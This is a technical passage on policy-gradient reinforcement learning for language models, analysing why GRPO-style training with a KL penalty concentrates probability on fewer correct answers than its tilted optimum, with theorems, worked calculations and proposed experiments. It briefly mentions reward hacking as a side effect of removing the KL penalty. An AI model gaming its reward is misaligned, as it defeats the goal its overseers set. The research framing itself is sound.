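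GRPO's group mean is a noisy estimate of the same baseline. For one-token answers, it also prevents the runaway commitment in the example above. If a policy gives the same wrong answer eight times, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change, so GRPO's committal rate on that answer is zero. The policy then stays the same until a different answer appears by chance. The protection against runaway commitment is weaker deeper in a response, because a mediocre token can receive a positive advantage whenever its response happens to succeed.

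### Convergence at a constant step size

The vanilla gradient's committal rate of 1 is exactly at the allowed limit. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled version still converges in bandits with free logits. For any constant step size, the probability of the best action almost surely goes to 1. The proof first shows that the algorithm can't sample only one action forever, then that accumulated progress eventually exceeds accumulated noise. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to logits that are linear functions of shared features, under conditions on those features.

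The theorem bounds the average shortfall in reward by a constant times ln(T)/T, but only after an unspecified starting time, which can be long in simulations. The simulations used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ten runs of a million steps at each step size. All runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. At 100, one run was still stuck near a policy that always picks a suboptimal action when the simulation ended, and at 1,000, three were.

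*Regret* is the total expected reward lost relative to always taking the best action. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) finds a sharp threshold on the step size for two actions, close to the reward gap Δ. If Δ = 0.1 and the step size is 0.05, the paper's bound gives a regret of about 120 over a million steps, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the worse action. If the step size is 0.5, there is a problem with the same gap where regret over T steps grows at least as fast as T^0.8, up to logarithmic factors. In that problem, the best action gives a reward of +1 or −1 at random, averaging 0.1, and the other always gives 0. An early run of −1s makes the best action so rare that the policy hardly ever draws it again. A good token in a language model's response can have the same kind of bad luck if a mistake follows it.

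The step size must also shrink at least in proportion to 1/K as the number of actions, K, grows. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) claimed a 1/t rate for small enough steps, but Baudry and colleagues found a gap in the argument. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) expects the corrected proof to give a slightly weaker rate and proves a regret bound for very small steps. For ten actions with a smallest gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 1, his condition allows a step size of about 0.000005 over a million steps. Leaving out an unspecified constant, the bound is about 60 million, although regret over that many steps cannot exceed 1 million.

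In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (July 2026), Jia and Ouyang relaxed the condition on the step size. Working mainly in continuous time, they prove convergence at any constant step size, and logarithmic regret when the step size is below a threshold of order 1/K, where K is the number of actions. However, their regret bound includes a constant that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power K − 1, so it is informative only for small sets of actions. The bound doesn't conflict with Lattimore's lower bound, which requires the number of actions to grow with the logarithm of the run's length, because with that many actions the constant can exceed the largest possible regret.

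None of these theorems covers how the policy divides probability among equally good actions. *Small steps no more* assumes that no two actions have the same average reward and leaves ties as an open question. Lattimore's discrete-time proof allows several best actions but bounds only regret, which doesn't depend on how probability is divided among them.

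## How can training end up more concentrated than the tilted optimum?

With a KL penalty, the objective has one best policy, the tilted optimum, and exact gradient ascent with free logits eventually reaches it. But the penalty's correction to each answer's logit is scaled by that answer's probability, just as the reward's effect is, so it is weakest for answers that have become too rare. Training can stop before the penalty has corrected the excess concentration, or an answer can become so rare that it is no longer sampled.

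### The force that pulls a lost answer back

Write the penalised objective as Σ π(a) g(a), with g(a) = r(a) − β log(π(a)/π0(a)). Differentiating with respect to a logit works as it did for the plain reward, because the extra terms from the logarithm sum to zero. The vanilla update becomes

dz(a)/dt = π(a) { A(a) − β [ log(π(a)/π0(a)) − KL(π‖π0) ] }.

A policy that gives every action positive probability is stationary only when every curly bracket is zero. Then g(a) is the same for all actions, so π(a) is proportional to π0(a) exp(r(a)/β). The tilted optimum is therefore the only interior stationary point.

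If training has made an answer much rarer than it was under the base policy, the logarithm is very negative and the curly bracket is large and positive, but the factor π(a) in front shrinks the update. Suppose two answers have equal rewards, the base policy is even, β = 0.05, and one answer has fallen to a probability of 0.001. The bracket for the rare answer is 0.345, so its logit rises at 0.000345 and the other logit falls at the same rate. Their log-ratio therefore recovers at 2 × 0.001 × 0.345 = 0.00069 per unit of time. The natural gradient has no factor of π(a), so the log-ratio recovers at 0.345, about 500 times faster.

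Both pulls change as the answer recovers, and integrating them gives the time it needs to climb back to a probability of 0.1.

| Rare answer's probability | Pull, natural | Pull, vanilla | Time to reach 0.1, natural | Time to reach 0.1, vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 0.0046 | 15 | 260 |
| 0.001 | 0.345 | 0.00069 | 23 | 1,740 |
| 0.0001 | 0.461 | 0.00009 | 29 | 12,400 |

The vanilla gradient took about 55 units to raise expected reward in the 3 + 4 example from 70% to 99%, while an answer with probability 0.001 takes about 760 units just to double.

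These numbers assume the exact penalty, but common GRPO code estimates it from samples. The DeepSeekMath report gives the estimate for each sampled token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π0(a)/π(a). If the code differentiates that expression but not the sampling, the average pull on a logit is β(π0(a) − π(a)). A penalty on KL(π0‖π), which swaps the arguments of the exact penalty, would give the same pull. In the example it is 0.025 on the rare answer's logit, about 70 times stronger than the exact penalty's pull. Answers with equal rewards still end up in the base policy's ratio. But nearly all of that pull comes from the one draw in a thousand that produces the rare answer, with a weight of about 500, so any cap on the size of an update would remove much of it. How much of the slowdown applies to a real run therefore depends on how the penalty is implemented, which few papers discuss.

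### How fast the penalised update converges

The closest theorem concerns an entropy bonus, not a KL penalty, but a small identity connects the two. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes it as a lemma:

−KL(π‖π0) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log π0(a).

A KL penalty of strength β is thus an entropy bonus of strength β with β log π0(a) added to each reward. The same work concludes that the regularised policy cannot collapse, since its optimum gives every action a non-zero probability. This is true of the optimum, but it doesn't establish how long training takes to get there, and a non-zero probability can be very small. With β = 0.05, the tilted optimum for 3 + 4 gives the wrong answer "8" a probability of about one in a billion.

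Mei and colleagues get their exponential rate for the bonus by measuring how far the logits, multiplied by the bonus strength τ, are from the rewards, ignoring any constant added to all of them. Each gradient step multiplies this distance by at most

1 − τη · (smallest action probability),

where η is the learning rate. The probabilities never fall below some positive floor c, so the shortfall in the penalised objective shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2τηct) over t steps. Because c sits in the exponent, this can still be very slow. With τ = 0.05, η = 0.4 and c = 0.001, the guaranteed reduction in distance is 0.002% per step, or about 35,000 steps to halve it. The two-answer example halves it in roughly 4,100 steps, because the rare answer's probability grows on the way. At the one-in-a-billion floor the guarantee says nothing useful, though a wrong answer that settles slowly doesn't matter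 much for the split between right ones.

A smaller β brings the optimum closer to full accuracy but weakens the pull towards it. Mei and colleagues face this trade-off when they try to remove the bias the bonus introduces. They suggest training with the bonus until the best action is at least as likely as any other, then switching it off. Their bound for the first phase grows like exp(1/τ), which is about 485 million at τ = 0.05. They also analyse a bonus that fades as 1/log t, but could prove only partial results because the smallest probability goes to zero as the policy approaches the reward-maximising one.

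### Three routes to excess concentration

**Overshoot.** Even with exact gradients and a penalty from the first step, the vanilla gradient does not go straight to the tilted optimum. In the 3 + 4 example the base policy is 0.6 for "7", 0.1 for "seven" and 0.3 for "8". With β = 0.25 the optimum is (0.850, 0.142, 0.008), which keeps the 6-to-1 ratio between the two right answers. Integrating the penalised update numerically gives this path:

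| Time | Expected reward | "7" to "seven" | Excess concentration (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 17 | 0.94 | 11 | 0.12 |
| 35 | 0.96 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 55 | 0.97 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 85 | 0.98 | 7 | 0.03 |
| limit | 0.992 | 6 | 0 |

Early on, the reward outweighs the penalty and widens the gap, as it does without a penalty. The penalty outweighs the reward only once the policy is nearly always right and the reward's push has faded. Stopping this run at 94% accuracy, where expected reward has begun to flatten, would leave the policy at its most concentrated.

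With β = 0.25, the overshoot mostly disappears within a hundred units. Close to the optimum, the remaining error in the log-ratio decays with a time constant of 4.1/β, which is 16 units here, about 100 at DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, and about 4,100 at 0.001. The ratio also climbs higher when β is small. At β = 0.001, the penalty would have almost no effect on how the policy splits its probability during a normal run.

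**Answers lost to sampling.** The recovery rates above are averages, and in a sampled run, recovery comes in rare jumps. As the last section showed, a group of eight seldom contains an answer with a probability of 0.001. If the method adds the penalty to each response's reward and subtracts the group mean, a group that contains the answer raises the log-ratio by 0.076η, and the other groups leave it unchanged. Computing the KL divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary would remove this noise at every prefix the model visits, and it takes little extra compute because the model already produces all the logits. It would not help with an opening that the model no longer writes, because the tokens after that opening get no training.

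With no penalty (β = 0), nothing restores the probability of an answer the policy has lost, so the run keeps whatever imbalance developed during training, such as the 33-to-1 split at 99% accuracy in the earlier calculation. Sampling noise can add to this imbalance.

Dropping the KL penalty need not narrow a model's range of solutions by every measure. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on steering exploration, reviews methods that remove, anneal or replace the penalty. These methods can widen coverage, measured by pass@k, though they often make training unstable, lead to reward hacking or lower pass@1. Pass@k rises when a model begins to solve problems that the base model almost never solved, which a strong penalty hinders. It does not measure the ratio between two answers that the base model already knew, so the same run can raise pass@k and distort that ratio.

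### What language models show

No published experiment on a language model appears to have measured excess concentration directly, by comparing a trained model's entropy with that of the tilted distribution at the same expected reward. Several address it indirectly.

The most useful is a benchmark by d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Their ModeBench has five kinds of problem with many right answers, among them graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and Python code. A program checks each answer and also returns which solution it is, so that two wordings of one colouring count as the same *mode*. Their measure of variety, PCMD, is the chance that two correct responses to the same prompt use different modes:

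PCMD = 1 − Σ q(c)²,

where q(c) is the share of correct responses that use mode c.

PCMD can be used to test whether a policy is more concentrated than the tilted optimum. All correct responses earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps their base-model proportions at any β, and its PCMD equals the base model's. In the "yes"/"yep" example, PCMD is 0.35 for the base policy and for every row of the tilted table, but 0.08 for the trained policy (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). A fall in PCMD on a given prompt therefore indicates concentration beyond the optimum, whether or not the run had a penalty.

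d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B under three objectives, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, on each of the five domains with five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the base model solved 73 of 128 held-out prompts in more than one way, and after Dr. GRPO training that number was as low as 22.

The inference is weakened by the fact that the test prompts were not the ones the model trained on, and the tilted optimum only describes the training prompts. PCMD also needs a minimum number of correct responses, so its average over prompts can fall simply because the trained model now solves hard prompts on which it has only one method. This second effect does not explain the Python count as easily, since a more accurate model should, if anything, show more prompts with several solutions.

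The same team also varied the KL coefficient β on Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaging over the three domains where the starting model was right often enough to measure. A larger β kept more variety and lowered pass@8. At their optima, these runs would all have the same PCMD, so the difference in variety suggests that the runs with small β had drifted away from their own targets. The result doesn't show how they drifted, because a large β also keeps a run near its starting point throughout training, and Cui and colleagues' run with a penalty showed a similar trade of accuracy for entropy.

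d'Aliberti and colleagues reach the same diagnosis in theory. In an idealised model of solution modes, they show that right-or-wrong rewards do not themselves favour concentration and that the optimisation causes it, with both the chance of drawing a rare mode and its expected gradient going to zero. Their remedy, called replay, stores one correct example of each mode the model has ever found and keeps training on all of them equally. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding it to MaxRL gave a pass@8 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's and 1.9 times as many effective modes. Replay weighted by how often the model had found each mode kept less variety, and on graph colouring the equal weighting recovered about 0.6 more modes per prompt. This supports the idea that rediscovery is the bottleneck, though equal replay also changes the target: it pushes towards equal shares, which can leave a policy less concentrated than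 the tilted optimum.

Commercial models are highly concentrated on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 of its graph colourings right at the third difficulty level, and 95.1% of pairs of correct answers to the same prompt were the same colouring. Nobody outside the company knows the proportions in which its base model produces the correct colourings, so outsiders can't tell how much of this concentration the tilted optimum required and how much training added.

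A small experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues gives evidence against this extra concentration. They trained a policy over 100 actions, starting from a distribution with four bumps. Two separate regions, each a quarter of the actions, earned the reward, and GRPO recovered both for every β above 0. The rare-answer problem hardly arises with so few actions and with rewarded regions that all start with a fair share of probability, and a run this small can continue until it converges. But in their language-model experiment, where Qwen3-1.7B looked for paths through a graph, GRPO with a KL penalty ended with fairly low variety in its routes. Adding a reward for variety raised it significantly.

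*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) comes closest to measuring how far a trained model q is from its exact target σ. The distance is hard to compute because the target's normalising constant Z sums over all possible texts. The method uses samples to bound log Z from above and below, then uses these bounds to estimate the KL divergence between q and σ in both directions.

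| Setting | KL(q‖σ) for PPO | KL(σ‖q) for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |
| Second | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.87 ± 0.20 |
| Third (average over a family of targets) | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 14.07 ± 0.50 |

So PPO left the first quantity well above zero, even though its objective is to minimise it. A policy that is too narrow usually has the larger divergence in the second column. For example, the two divergences between the "yes"/"yep" policy (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and its tilted counterpart are 0.13 and 0.21. Only the first setting has that pattern. Divergence also increases when probability is in the wrong place, so these numbers show that a trained model can miss its target by a wide margin, but not that it is too concentrated.

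Some researchers avoid the problem by training on a different objective. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) fine-tunes with generative flow networks, which learn to produce each text with probability proportional to its reward, whereas PPO is designed to raise the expected reward. If the reward is π0(a) exp(r(a)/β), the training target is the tilted distribution. *GFlowRL* (2026) scales this up by replacing a learned estimate of Z, which the paper identifies as a main source of instability, with an estimate from the current batch. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2,048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above its predecessor FlowRL. The rating shows that the approach can compete on skill, but it doesn't measure whether the model matches its target distribution.

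### Is the optimum itself narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the collapse comes from the target distribution itself. Training with a KL penalty tries to match the tilted distribution, which is often already concentrated at the settings people use. The paper's project page (2026) gives two reasons. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with a KL coefficient β such as 0.001 the optimum is effectively a single answer. Second, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, so lowering β doesn't make an answer the base model rarely gave any more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one.

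The first reason is decisive when rewards are graded. If one answer scores 0.80 and another 0.81, then at β = 0.001 the optimum favours the second by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, derives that when a single output has the highest reward, the optimum becomes a point mass on it as β goes to 0. In that limit, a model that always produces that image has reached the optimum, so its excess concentration is zero.

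The argument is weaker for right-or-wrong rewards, which have no unique maximum. The tilted optimum then keeps the base model's proportions among right answers. If the base model favors one right answer over another by 6 to 1 and the trained model favors it by 33 to 1, the objective accounts for the 6 to 1 ratio and something else accounts for the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues' view would explain the falls in PCMD only if rewards differed among correct responses, and in ModeBench they do not. The objective and training can both contribute to concentration in one run. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates their contributions using the *collision probability* Σ π(a)², the chance that two draws agree. The difference in collision probability between the fitted policy and the tilted optimum comes from training, and the difference between the tilted optimum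 and the desired policy comes from the objective. If the "yes"/"yep" base policy is the desired one, its collision probability is 0.54, the tilted optimum's at 99% reward is 0.64, and the trained policy's is 0.90. The objective then accounts for 0.10 of the rise and training for 0.26. This decomposition is an accounting identity, and the paper does not measure either part.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by raising the reward of good answers that the base model seldom gives. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum if the reward of the one rarer in the base model is higher by β times the log of the ratio of the more common answer's base-model probability to the rarer one's. For "yep" to match "yes", its reward must rise by 0.52 at β = 0.417, but by only 0.00125 at β = 0.001. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.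 By the recovery calculation, though, the correction would act slowly on an answer that has already become rare, because the added reward is tiny at small β and is still multiplied by the answer's current probability.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective, which the KL penalty only opposes. But with equal rewards that objective is flat, as the first section noted, so the pressure must come from the gradient path. The paper's proposed fix is consistent with this. It divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which cancels the factor π(a) in the expected update. If the update treats the divided reward as fixed, each logit moves at r(a) − π(a) Σ r(b) and stops where probability is proportional to reward. With equal rewards, "yes" and "yep" would then become equally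 likely, whatever the base model preferred, but rare draws would produce very large updates.

The optimum can also be narrow because of the network. Dymetman rewrites the distance to the tilted optimum for two candidate policies π and π′ as

KL(π‖p) − KL(π′‖p) = [ KL(π‖π0) − KL(π′‖π0) ] − (1/β) [ accuracy of π − accuracy of π′ ].

Suppose a network can represent only two policies for the first example, a broad one that keeps the 3.5-to-1 ratio and is right 98% of the time, and a collapsed one that always answers "yes". Their divergences from the base policy are 0.051 and 0.357 nats, so the broad policy is closer to the target as long as β is above about 0.065. Below that, the 2-point gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of "yep", so the collapsed policy is the best reachable one and training longer would not help. Dymetman presents this effect as a qualitative prediction, and how much a large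 transformer restricts the reachable policies is an open question.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Other features of a training run could produce the same excess concentration. Clipping limits the gains of rare correct tokens but not those of dominant ones. Sample reuse makes each batch move the policy further, which Petrenko and colleagues say amplifies entropy collapse. An adaptive optimiser such as AdamW may keep taking sizeable steps on noise after the reward signal has faded. A reward model that scores equally good answers slightly differently moves the optimum itself, because a score gap of β between two answers changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of e.

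Measuring the excess is cheaper than the lack of published numbers suggests. For right-or-wrong rewards, the tilted distribution with the same accuracy as the trained model is just a filtered sample from the base model: draw responses, keep the right ones, and keep enough wrong ones to match the trained model's accuracy. If the base model is right with probability C and the trained one with probability C′, the entropy of that distribution is

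H = (average of −log π0 over the kept responses) − C′ log(C′/C) − (1 − C′) log((1 − C′)/(1 − C)).

For "yes"/"yep"/"no" with C = 0.9 and C′ = 0.99, the tilted optimum's entropy is 0.652 − 0.071 = 0.58 nats, as in the first section's table. The trained model's entropy is the average of −log π over its own responses, and the excess concentration is the tilted optimum's entropy minus this average. For graded rewards, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a substitute for the tilted distribution, which draws a Poisson-distributed number of candidates and keeps the best. At the same expected reward, its divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution's. Rescaling each next-token distribution is not an accurate shortcut. For the case where the reward is the base model's own log-probability, Tomihari and Sato prove that the resulting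 error depends on how varied each token's continuations are.

The calculation also assumes that no randomness comes from outside the model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the model has only one possible action and a fair coin then decides the reward. Tilting whole trajectories raises the probability of success above one half, which no policy can do. A model that calls unpredictable tools therefore needs a target that doesn't change the probabilities of the tools' responses.

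The design is a set of matched runs, each changing one thing. All runs use prompts that have several distinguishable right answers and that the base model answers correctly between 10% and 90% of the time.

| Change | Result if softmax dynamics cause the excess | Result if another cause does |
|---|---|---|
| Push logits by the advantage without the factor π(a) | Excess nearly disappears | Excess stays |
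| One update per batch, no clipping, full precision, plain gradient steps | Excess stays | Excess shrinks as the responsible feature goes |
| Same β, several times more steps | Excess peaks, then decays, faster for larger β | Excess stays, if the network can't represent the optimum |
| Larger groups and smaller steps | Excess barely changes | Excess shrinks, if sampling causes it |
| Start from a model fine-tuned on the filtered base samples | Policy stays near the optimum | Policy leaves it for a narrower one |

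The last row is the strictest test of Dymetman's explanation. If the network can represent the tilted optimum, a penalized run that starts there should stay there, because the average update is zero. If the policy becomes more concentrated anyway, either the network could not represent the optimum or one of the rival features moved the policy away from it. The test in the second row distinguishes these two cases.

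The dynamics also predict that concentration depends on the starting gap between solutions. If the base model splits two right answers 36 to 34, they should stay nearly balanced, but if it splits them 6 to 1, the more common one should come to dominate. There is no reason to expect this dependence from clipping or numerical rounding. ModeBench already records which solution each response uses, so its base and trained models would be enough for an initial check.
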